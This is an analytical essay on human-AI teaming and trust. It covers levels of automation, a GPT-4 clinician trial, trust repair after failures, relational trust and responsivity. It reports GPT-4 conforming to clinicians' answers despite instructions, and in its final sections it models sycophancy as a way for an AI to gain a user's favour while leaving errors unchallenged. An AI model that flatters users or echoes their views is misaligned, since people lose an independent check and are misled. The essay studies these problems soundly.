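The team won with 52 points out of 60, while the runner-up had 39. One competition can't show how much of that lead came from Coactive Design, because the teams also differed in their engineers and walking software. The winning team included inventors of the method, so another team might have used it less well.

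### Why not choose a level of automation?

Many designers choose a level of automation. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels, based on work with remotely operated underwater robots. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. At level 10 the computer acts on its own and ignores the person.

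In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue that levels of autonomy don't tell designers what to build. A machine's level also depends on how someone defines its task. A car that can follow a road but can't handle traffic is fully autonomous if the task is to follow an empty road, but only partly autonomous if the task is to drive across town.

Higher levels of automation don't always give the machine more power. If a satnav offers three routes and the driver has no other map, it has ruled out every route it didn't show. A satnav that picks one route but lets her see all the others may leave her with more control.

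Suppose a satnav's designers let it choose a route without first offering the driver alternatives. This raises its level on the automation scale. An analysis of dependencies shows that the driver can no longer see the alternatives or intervene before the satnav chooses. The designers could then restore either ability without asking her to plan the whole route herself.

Some of these criticisms concern uses that Sheridan never intended. The original table described a single decision, not the whole work of a team. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote him as saying the levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation".

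There is still a good case for keeping levels, because they let researchers compare systems that do very different jobs. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments by degree of automation, which combines the level with the stage of the task that the machine takes over. Their meta-analysis found the trade-off described earlier between routine performance and coping with failures, which a dependency table for one lung-scan aid couldn't reveal.

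But the comparison is sound only if the ranking is. Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined the results from complex work settings and questioned whether the ranking method can support conclusions about performance and workload. Wickens (2017) argues in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that researchers can address some doubts about the model's usefulness in design by simplifying it in some respects and elaborating it in others.

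Designers can use both approaches. The level of automation can help them recognize early that a system that acts by itself may leave its operator unprepared for a failure. They have to look at the particular task to decide what that operator needs to see and do.

### A trial with 70 clinicians

Everett and colleagues designed their trial in response to a puzzling result from Goh and colleagues, in which physicians using GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working through each case with the clinician. The clinician and GPT-4 each analysed the case, then GPT-4 produced a table showing where they agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. The clinician could question any of it before giving a final answer.

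The 70 clinicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as Google or medical databases, then saw the AI's analysis and decided whether to revise their answers.

| | Average diagnostic score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
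| Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis after answering | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The study's summary gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median rather than the average. The 75% is the 43 clinicians' score on their own first answers, so there was no separate control group. Their gain of 6.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.6) therefore includes any benefit from taking a second look at the case.

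Seeing the AI's analysis first had no clear overall advantage. The groups differed by 3.0 points (−1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 10 points. However, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps.

Among the clinicians who answered first, the score for those decisions rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 8%. Most of the drops were one point out of four.

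Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over Goh's trial to the collaborative design, because both trials used the same cases and scoring, and the AI alone did about equally well in each. But only 8% of the clinicians in the newer trial had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the older one. A group using ordinary ChatGPT in the newer trial would have allowed a fairer comparison.

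The design also didn't always work as intended. The AI left out the joint table in 10% of the cases where the clinician had answered first, so the clinician couldn't observe the comparison. It sometimes gave different diagnoses for the same case, which made it less predictable. In one case it said that a patient had a fever when her temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold. Directability did work here, because the AI corrected itself when the clinician pointed out the error.

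### When the second opinion isn't independent

The clearest influence in the trial was the clinicians' effect on the AI's answers, even though the instructions explicitly told the AI to disregard the clinician's input. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases in which the AI had seen the clinician's answers with 29 cases, matched by patient, in which it had answered first. All three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of cases in the first group and 3% in the second. The recommended next steps overlapped completely in 52% and 24% of cases, respectively.

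In an invented example, a clinician is right in 80 cases out of 100, and an independent AI is right in 90% of the cases she gets right and 90% of those she gets wrong. Both are therefore right in 72 cases. If they also agree on the same wrong diagnosis in 1 case, they are right in 72 of the 73 cases where they agree, or about 99%.

If the AI instead repeats her diagnosis in a random 40% of cases and answers independently in the rest, they agree in about 84 of every 100 cases and are right in about 75 of those, or 90%. Agreement is now more common but much less informative. If the clinician still treats agreement as near-certain proof, she will overlook about 9 errors in every 100 cases instead of 1.

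The Royal Majesty's autopilot alarm had the same weakness. A hospital could avoid the problem by having the AI analyse each case in a separate session before it receives the clinician's answer, and then showing both answers together. Telling the AI to ignore what it has already read is a weaker safeguard.

The evidence that the AI influenced clinicians is less direct. Everett and colleagues suggest that its answers are more persuasive when clinicians see them before finishing their own assessment. The group that saw the AI's analysis first scored higher on final diagnoses and next steps, which fits that idea, since relying on a system that scores 87% would raise most clinicians' scores. But these clinicians may also have scored higher because they judged the AI's suggestions well. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's answers, so the trial can't show which order leads clinicians to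 accept more wrong advice.

### Can the pair beat the better partner?

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations did better at creating content than at making decisions. They tended to outperform the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

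The clinicians' trial fits this pattern. Both groups with the AI scored higher than clinicians without it, but neither scored higher than the AI alone. The differences from the AI's score were small and not statistically significant, and the AI's score came from only 30 answers, so either the clinicians with the AI or the AI alone could still have a modest advantage.

The two ratios from the earlier section on reliance help explain why a pair so often ends up between its members. Suppose that in 100 cases both are right in 68, only the AI is right in 19, only the clinician is right in 7, and neither is right in 6. The AI alone scores 87 and the clinician alone scores 75. If she chooses between the two answers, the pair scores

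68 + 19 × RAIR + 7 × RSR,

where RAIR applies to the cases in which only the AI is right and RSR to those in which only she is.

The physicians whose language model cited sources had an RAIR of 0.643 and an RSR of 0.646. At those ratios, the pair would score about 85. To beat the AI alone without a change in RSR, the clinician would have to accept more than 76% of the AI's correct answers in the cases where she was wrong. If she always chose the right answer when either of them had it, the pair would score 94. They could score higher only if their discussion produced a right answer that neither had at the start.

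This becomes harder as the AI improves. If the AI is right in 95 cases and the clinician alone is right in only 2 of the others, she must accept more than 90% of its corrections to beat it, even if she never gives up a right answer of her own. The clinicians worked with a version of GPT-4 between December 2024 and January 2025, so a newer model could well make fewer mistakes for them to catch.

Developers can instead train a system to help where people are weakest. Everett and colleagues cite work by Wilder and colleagues, who studied how well pathologists detected breast cancer in lymph node tissue, then trained a model to do best where the pathologists did poorly and to learn when to defer to them. In the example above, this would mean raising the number of cases that at least one partner gets right and making it easier to tell which partner to follow.

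"AI alone" can also be a misleading comparison. The AI's 87% depended on written cases that already contained the patient's history, examination and test results, which clinicians had gathered before the trial began. Where law or policy requires a clinician to make the final decision, a hospital also needs to know whether she does better with the AI than without it.

### What coordination costs

Sharing work takes time, and limiting that time was one of the ten challenges for making automation a team player. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their 2014 paper doesn't directly address this challenge, but they expect the analysis to help designers put effort where it is most useful. Their team accepted a penalty for sending more data so that the operator could stay involved.

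In the hose runs, the operator paused the scripts an average of nine times and made seven corrections. If each pause took 20 seconds, the pauses would have taken up 3 minutes of a 30-minute run. That was time well spent because the robot's scripts failed so often. But if an aid makes one error in 1,000 cases, discussing every case for one minute would take nearly 17 hours per error caught, even if the discussions caught every error.

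Designers can use the dependency table to help limit these drawbacks by leaving some subtasks entirely to the machine. This choice is difficult for the subtask of finding spots, because an optional second search by the clinician may look like wasted effort on any single day. Its main benefit is to show her, over many scans, how far she can trust the aid. She could keep much of that benefit by searching only a random sample of scans herself, but she would then catch fewer of the aid's errors in the rest.

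The clinicians' trial provides little evidence about how much time using the AI adds, because no separate group worked without it. Clinicians averaged 631 seconds per case when they saw the AI's analysis first and 688 seconds when they answered first, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Is "teammate" the wrong word?

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling machines teammates. He argues that the word encourages people to trust a machine as they would a colleague and obscures people's responsibility for what it does. He would rather have designers build powerful tools that people control.

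Some of the clinicians' behaviour suggests why he is concerned. Those who had answered first were more likely to thank the AI or tell it that it had a great thought. In both groups, at least 96% said its recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. Higher confidence was often justified, since most scores didn't fall, but it wouldn't help in cases where the AI had made the answer worse.

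However, a machine can influence people even if they don't treat it as a colleague. Of the 43 clinicians who gave their own answers first, 14 entered only the required information and had no further conversation with the AI, yet all 14 changed their answers after seeing its analysis.

Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, defend teaming as a guide to which abilities developers should build into AI and how. On this view, a good teammate is a machine that people can observe, predict and direct, and calling it a teammate does not imply that its answers are right. The same features would suit Shneiderman's tools. The two sides disagree more about how the word "teammate" affects people who hear it than about the features.

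Researchers could test that by giving two groups the same system and calling it a tool in one group and a teammate in the other. They would need to measure appropriate reliance in each. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that many studies of system performance treat trust as reliance or compliance, but those measures wouldn't show whether people relied on the system appropriately.

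Designing a machine as a teammate doesn't necessarily make people complacent. The robot's operator, for example, intervened in half of the scripts and regularly stopped the robot to check its work. But he had seen it fail many times during development, and someone who is given the finished product as a "teammate" has not.

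## How trust recovers after a failure

The operator in the robotics competition kept working with a machine whose scripts failed about one time in six. He didn't have to believe that the next script would work, because he could see when one had failed and try something else. Researchers call trust that survives failures "resilient", but they mean two different things by it.

### Two meanings of resilience

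In one sense, trust is resilient if it resists falling when a system makes mistakes. De Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) studied this kind of resilience in three experiments, reported in *Almost Human*. Participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust held up better when the adviser was more humanlike, especially under greater uncertainty. When the advisers also made humanlike attempts to repair trust, the differences between them largely disappeared.

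*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, a replication, did not find the same resistance. In it, 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. Each adviser went in steps from always right to always wrong. Trust declined differently across the advisers, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. If the words were divided evenly, each adviser had only six at each level of reliability, so people had little time to form a relationship with any of them.

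The advice in both studies was getting worse, so trust should have fallen. Suppose an update lowers an assistant's accuracy from 90% to 50%, and its user would be right 65% of the time on her own. She gets 65 cases in 100 right if her trust falls with the assistant's accuracy and she goes back to her own judgement, but only 50 if a friendly voice keeps her trust high and she goes on accepting its answers. In the second case, the assistant's output is still replacing her own weighing of the evidence, which is automation bias, but a researcher who measured only how well her trust held up would record a success.

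Sometimes an error should barely reduce trust. By Laplace's rule, someone who has seen 5 errors in 100 outputs should estimate a 5.9% chance that the next output will be wrong, and one more error raises that estimate only to 6.8%. For someone who has seen only five outputs, all correct, a first error raises the estimate from 14% to 25%. How far trust should fall depends on the system's record, which a face or voice does not change.

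In the other sense, a working relationship is resilient if it can absorb errors and adjust to them. The image-reading software described earlier was right on 98% of clear scans but only 62% of blurred ones, or 80% overall. After finding several errors, a radiologist who had accepted every reading starts reading the blurred scans herself and gets 75% of them right, which raises overall accuracy to 86.5%. Her trust in the software's readings of blurred scans has fallen and may never recover, but she and the software together are now more accurate than before she found the errors.

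### Apologies and explanations

People often apologise to repair trust, and designers have copied this. ChatGPT apologises when an answer doesn't satisfy its user. In *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, Kox (2025) tested the effects of such messages in a series of simulated military missions.

In one experiment, 66 people, most of them students, had to get back to base in a video game while short of ammunition. A robot, which an experimenter secretly controlled, advised them three times on whether enemies were near. Its first advice was right. The second time, it reported no enemies, and the participant ran into one. Everyone then heard a message admitting that the advice had been wrong. For some participants, the message also explained that the enemy had carried an ally's weapon, which had led to a wrong classification. For others, it added "I am really sorry", and for the rest, it added both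 or neither.

Average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 5.06 to 4.01 after the error and then rose to 4.44. The rise was statistically significant only among people who heard both an explanation and an expression of regret (*p* < 0.001). It was just short of significant with regret alone (*p* = 0.056) and not significant with an explanation alone. Kox concludes that expressing regret was crucial. Regret had a modest effect on how trust changed over time (η² = 0.06, or about 6% of the variation not explained by other effects).

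The robot had not become more reliable. Participants gave their last rating after the third piece of advice but before they learned that the advice was correct, so they had no new evidence that the robot was accurate. The explanation was even a reason for caution, since the robot would presumably also misclassify the next enemy who carried an ally's weapon.

The apology also probably didn't repair much trust. The people who heard both additions had lost more trust than some of the other groups before they heard any apology, and unusually low ratings tend to rise on their own. At the end, people who had heard neither addition still trusted the robot more on average than people who had heard both, though the difference was not statistically significant.

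Including regret or an explanation in the robot's apology also made no significant difference to how likely people said they were to follow its advice. Their average rating fell from 6.09 out of 7 just before the error came to light to 4.43 after the robot's message. The trust questionnaire asked, among other things, whether the robot was honest and put the participant's interests first. An apology could raise those ratings while leaving people just as wary of the robot's ability to detect enemies, which would be a sensible response.

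### Stating uncertainty before the error

Kox also tested a preventive measure, in which a system states how certain it is before anything goes wrong. In this study, 64 civilians and 65 soldiers watched first-person videos of searches of two abandoned buildings. A drone flew ahead and reported on each floor. Its reports included a percentage, such as clearance "with 70% certainty", in one building but not the other. In both buildings it wrongly reported the second floor as clear, and the viewer came upon a thief or a smoking bomb. Half the participants then heard an apology that attributed the error to a faulty camera signal or faulty object detection and said the drone was sorry.

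| | Civilians | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the error, after it, and at the end (out of 6) | 4.45, 2.73, 3.29 | 4.19, 2.71, 3.43 |
| Average trust with and without percentages | 3.62 and 3.36 (η² = 0.11) | 3.54 and 3.35 (η² = 0.09) |
| Smaller fall in trust with percentages | Yes (η² = 0.05) | Not significant (*p* = 0.09) |
| Larger recovery with an apology | Yes, 0.80 against 0.34 points (η² = 0.08) | Not significant (*p* = 0.17) |

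Kox takes the difference between the groups as a reason to consider the culture of a system's users. But a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other don't establish that the groups differ, which would take a direct comparison.

It is odd that the civilians' trust rose more than twice as much with the apology as without it, because they were told that the drone's equipment had failed but nothing about a repair. If they believed the explanation, they had a reason not to trust the drone again until someone fixed the camera. Trust also rose a little without an apology, and Kox suggests that people took the uneventful minutes after the error as reassurance. Those minutes were only slight evidence that the drone was reliable.

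The smaller fall in trust with percentages is easier to defend. Suppose a viewer thinks the drone is equally likely to be good or bad. A good drone is right in 70% of the reports it marks as 70% certain and in 98% of its unqualified reports. A bad drone is right 40% of the time whatever it reports. After an error in a report marked 70%, the chance that the drone is good falls from 50% to

0.3/(0.3 + 0.6) = 33%.

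After an error in an unqualified report, it falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.6), or about 3%. So trust should fall less when the drone warned that it might be wrong, provided its percentages are accurate. One error can't show whether they are, but if they are, about 70 of every 100 floors marked 70% should turn out to be clear.

A 30% chance of danger is also a good reason to search the floor carefully, even though the drone advised moving forward. The participants watched recordings, so the study couldn't show whether the percentages made anyone more careful. Such an effect would matter more than a 0.43-point difference in trust after the error.

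### Relationship equity

*Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, by de Visser, Momen and colleagues, gives one account of how the history of a working relationship affects trust. Its central idea is relationship equity, the accumulated result of the costs and benefits, including social and emotional ones, that two partners exchange as they work together. For example, if each useful answer adds 1 and a serious error subtracts 8, a system that has given 20 useful answers still has a balance of 12 after the error. A system that has given only two falls to −6, and its user may give up on it.

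This could explain why people forgive a familiar system more readily than a new one. But the balance can also grow through exchanges that have nothing to do with accuracy. If a pleasant message adds 0.2, then 50 of them add 10, which is more than enough to outweigh a serious error. This can make sense between people, because a colleague who has made an effort for someone will probably make an effort again to fix a mistake. But a pleasant message from a program is no evidence of whether its next answer will be right.

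In an early study of people working with unmanned vehicles, de Visser and colleagues found that trust grew with experience even though the robot made many mistakes. Trust scores could have risen either because people learned which mistakes to expect and how to work around them, as the operators of the pasteurisation plant did, or because they stopped paying attention to the mistakes.

Trust can also fall too far. Kox recommends repairing trust when people have lost it in a system that deserves it. De Visser and colleagues describe an example in which people supervised four simulated drones, one of them unreliable. Feedback on the drones' performance helped people see which was faulty, but they also trusted the three reliable drones less than people did when all four were reliable. Those three deserved more trust, which an operator could earn by showing each drone's record, without needing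 to apologize. De Visser and colleagues also report that recent reviews found that attempts to repair trust and to lower expectations in advance were sometimes ineffective.

### From calibrated trust to trusting

Erin Chiou, an engineering researcher at Arizona State University, thinks calibration is too narrow a goal. She developed a relational view of trust with John Lee, of Lee and See. On this view, designers should support a process of trusting in which the person and the system can influence each other, rather than aim to maximise or even calibrate trust.

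In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee argue that research on trust calibration has mostly assumed that a person supervises a capable machine and decides when to rely on it, so the remedy for poor trust is better information at a better time. They agree that people need information, but they think calibration leaves out the limits of information. In complex work, some of it is always missing, and people may still face a hard choice even if they have it all. Too much information can also tire people until they hand over the decision, and their sense of responsibility, to the machine.

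The relational view describes trust with four concepts. The situation is what each party stands to gain or lose from each combination of their choices. Semiotics concerns the signals the parties exchange and how each interprets them. Strategy is how each party acts given how the other may respond. Sequence is how earlier exchanges shape later ones.

### A conflict of goals

In a scenario from Kox's dissertation, a robot recommends a route, and the soldier following it meets a hazard without warning. In one version, the robot's message attributes the failure to a sensor. In another, the message says that the robot deliberately recommended a faster route over a safer one because its programming ranked speed and the group's safety above the soldier's safety.

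Suppose the soldier has a 3% risk of injury on the fast route and a 1% risk on the safe route. The safe route takes longer, and the delay adds half a percentage point to the risk for each of ten others who are waiting. The expected number of injuries is 0.03 on the fast route and 0.01 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.06 on the safe one, so the fast route is better for the group but worse for the soldier. This would be true even if the robot detected every hazard perfectly.

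The semiotic problem is that the soldier takes "recommended" to mean "safest for me", while the robot's designers meant "best for the group". A record of how often the robot detects hazards wouldn't correct this misunderstanding.

The robot would do better to display both routes and the risks of each before they set off, and to let the soldier object. He may know that the others have already reached shelter, in which case the safe route is better for everyone. If they are still exposed, he can at least walk the fast route more carefully.

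When the soldier learns of the conflict matters because the robot will recommend other routes. If he finds out only afterwards that it put the group's interests ahead of his, he may reject its next several recommendations, even those that serve both. A soldier who knew about the conflict beforehand, and whose objections sometimes changed the route, has learned when to expect the next one.

The soldier may still not get his way, because Chiou and Lee want a machine to put shared goals, such as the commander's, ahead of its user's own when the two conflict. Trust in the robot would not settle whether the commander was right to expose the soldier to that extra risk, which is a question about command.

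### Experiments on cooperation

In earlier experiments, reported in *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience*, Chiou (2016) studied how people treat a machine that shares resources with them. Each participant assigned patients and staff to rooms in a simulated hospital, while an automated agent ran another hospital. The participant and the agent could pass staff to each other, and the pace of work changed partway through. One version of the agent was more cooperative than the other.

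In the first part, staff moved between the hospitals only when one side asked and the other accepted. Participants worked with both versions of the agent. They gave more staff to the cooperative one, and the two hospitals together treated more patients. In the second part, each side could give staff without being asked or promised anything in return. Two groups of 25 people each worked with a different version, and the group with the cooperative agent gave staff at more useful times.

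The two sides transferred more staff when neither had to negotiate, and their joint scores were higher. However, this comparison is between separate experiments, so other differences between them may have contributed. The joint score is also a poor measure of how people respond to cooperation, because an agent that shares more staff can raise it even if the person does nothing differently.

When the pace went from slow to fast, people reciprocated with the less cooperative agent but not with the more cooperative one. In the second part, more reciprocity with the less cooperative agent did not lead to better joint results. Returning staff helps only if the other hospital needs them at that moment.

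These experiments examined resilience to a change in workload. The agent varied in generosity but not in accuracy, so the results don't show how people would treat a cooperative agent that gave them wrong information. Chiou also left cooperation between parties with conflicting goals to future research.

### Measuring responsivity

Chiou and Lee acknowledge that a process of trusting is hard to test and propose measuring responsivity instead. They define responsivity as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations within specific goal environments. Their team listed 15 problems that can affect trust when people work with machines and grouped them into five draft criteria.

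| Criterion | What the machine should do |
|---|---|
| Ability | Have what it needs for the task, and report in good time when it doesn't |
| Human-centred | Anticipate the person's needs and notice when they have missed a signal |
| Collaboration | Make clear who does what, and take the initiative when that is appropriate |
| Contextualization | Monitor changes in its surroundings and in its own capabilities |
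| Prioritization | Put shared goals ahead of its user's own when they conflict |

A literature search returned 2,981 titles, and the team selected 315 for full review. Chiou and Lee report substantial support for every criterion and no gaps so far. This is mildly reassuring, because a search built around the criteria is more likely to find studies that support them than topics they omit.

In *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*, Lee, Chiou and colleagues (2025) turned the criteria into a questionnaire called MATRIX and added communication as a sixth heading. The score for each ability depends on how much it would benefit the task and how often the machine shows it. In their sample ratings, a useful ability that rarely appears scores 1, while an irrelevant one that never appears scores 4. A machine therefore isn't marked down for lacking an ability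 the task doesn't require. In a survey, machines scored higher on a task that suited them than on one that didn't.

The team also built a test environment, MASTOPIA, in which people use a language model to search hundreds of news documents for a terrorist threat. The planned study has 110 participants and two versions of the model, one more responsive than the other. Lee and colleagues want to know how responsivity relates to performance and trust, and whether they can predict it from people's behaviour.

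In pilot data, the responsive version got higher and more consistent responsivity scores. So people noticed the difference the researchers had built in, but the scores don't show that it helped them identify the right suspect. The pilot also produced evidence of copy-pasted responses. If participants were pasting the model's answers into their reports without reading the documents, a more responsive model might only have made that easier.

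### The case for keeping calibration

The strongest reason to keep calibration as a goal is that researchers can check it by comparing what a person expects of a system with what the system does. The officers of the Royal Majesty had trusted their GPS comfortably for three and a half years, and only a comparison with the ship's true position could show that their trust had become misplaced.

Calibration can also account for conflicting goals better than its critics suggest, because Lee and See already included purpose among the bases of trust. The soldier who thought the robot put his safety first misjudged its purpose, so his trust was badly calibrated even if he knew exactly how accurate the robot was.

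The critics are right that calibration is hard to apply when people can change the system. If a radiologist sets an aid to mark fainter spots, it will find more tumours and raise more false alarms, and what she has learned about its reliability will be out of date. Kox makes a similar point, that calibrated trust is never permanently fixed. But each time the aid changes, the radiologist still needs to know what it can now do. Responsivity may help her find out by letting her question the aid and see how it responds, but whether her conclusion is correct is still a question of calibration.

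Calibration helps people judge when to rely on a system but doesn't make the system worth relying on, so goals other than accuracy still need their own measures. A perfectly calibrated user may know that a system is useless, and a well-calibrated soldier may know exactly how little weight a robot gives to his safety.

### Active exploration for trusting

People can also test a system themselves. The psychologist Robert Hoffman, whom Kox quotes, describes trust as "a continual process of active exploration and evaluation of trustworthiness and reliability". In what he calls "active exploration for trusting", users probe a system to find its limits, before they depend on it or between the times they do.

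People are much more likely to see an automated system's errors if they test it on the kinds of cases it handles badly. Suppose that 10% of scans are blurred, and that the software misreads 38% of those and 2% of the clear ones, for an overall error rate of 5.6%. A radiologist who tests it on five random scans with known answers has a 25% chance of seeing an error (1 − 0.944<sup>5</sup>). If she suspects that blur is a problem and tests the software on five blurred scans instead, the chance is 91% (1 − 0.62<sup>5</sup>).

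The same method can show whether trust should return after a failure. Suppose the maker reports that an update has fixed the problem with blurred scans. If the update failed, the software has less than a 1% chance of reading ten blurred scans correctly in a row (0.62<sup>10</sup>). It has an 82% chance of reading ten clear ones correctly whether the update worked or not (0.98<sup>10</sup>). Ten correct readings in a row are therefore strong evidence of a repair if the scans were blurred, but almost no evidence if they were clear. An apology is weaker evidence because the maker can apologize just as easily when the repair has failed.

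An officer on the Royal Majesty could have unplugged the antenna in harbour and found that a steady map and a silent alarm didn't prove the system was working. The test would have taken only a few minutes, but the officer would have had to be curious about a device that had always worked.

Exploration works only if the user knows the right answers, or knows someone who does, and thinks of the kind of failure to look for. Its results may also go out of date if the system learns from its users. The people who trust a system most have the least reason to test it, so an employer who wants this kind of testing will probably have to schedule it.

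### Responsive or merely pleasing?

A language model is sycophantic when its answers lean towards what the user seems to want to hear. Much of what makes a system responsive, such as adapting to a person's preferences and habits, could also make it sycophantic. In theory, Chiou and Lee's criteria rule out sycophancy, since a machine that puts shared goals first must sometimes contradict its user. But a user filling in a questionnaire may not be able to tell whether a model understood her or just agreed with her.

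In the clinicians' trial, GPT-4's answers drifted towards diagnoses it had already seen, and nearly all the clinicians said it had made them more confident. The trial did not establish whether this confidence came from good advice or from hearing their own opinions repeated. Civilians in Kox's study gave higher trust ratings after an apology that offered no evidence of better performance. These results make the worry about sycophancy plausible, but neither study varied it while holding everything else constant.

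The concept of relationship equity suggests when a model would benefit from pleasing a user. Suppose a user is right in 80 of 100 cases, and neither of two models contradicts her when she is right. In the 20 cases where she is wrong, a candid model contradicts her 18 times and a sycophantic one only 6 times. If each agreement adds 1 to the balance of relationship equity and each contradiction subtracts 1, the candid model ends with 82 − 18 = 64 and the sycophantic one with 94 − 6 = 88. The sycophantic model leaves 14 errors unchallenged, compared with 2 for the candid one.

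Now let a share *s* of those errors come to light later, each at a cost of 5. The balances become

64 − 10*s* for the candid model and 88 − 70*s* for the sycophantic one,

which are equal when *s* is 40%. If fewer errors than that surface, the user ends up preferring the model that serves her worse. As with careless checking, the danger is greatest where mistakes rarely come to light, such as in advice about a quarrel.

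An environment like MASTOPIA would suit a test of this, because its documents contain a right answer. Researchers could give people three versions of the same model: one that only answers questions, one that also points out missed documents and disagrees when the evidence warrants it, and one that supports whichever suspect the user already favours. They would record which suspect each person named, and measure trust before and after revealing the culprit. If people trusted the agreeable version most before the reveal but also named the wrong suspect most often when using it, trust ratings would be a poor guide to which version to build.
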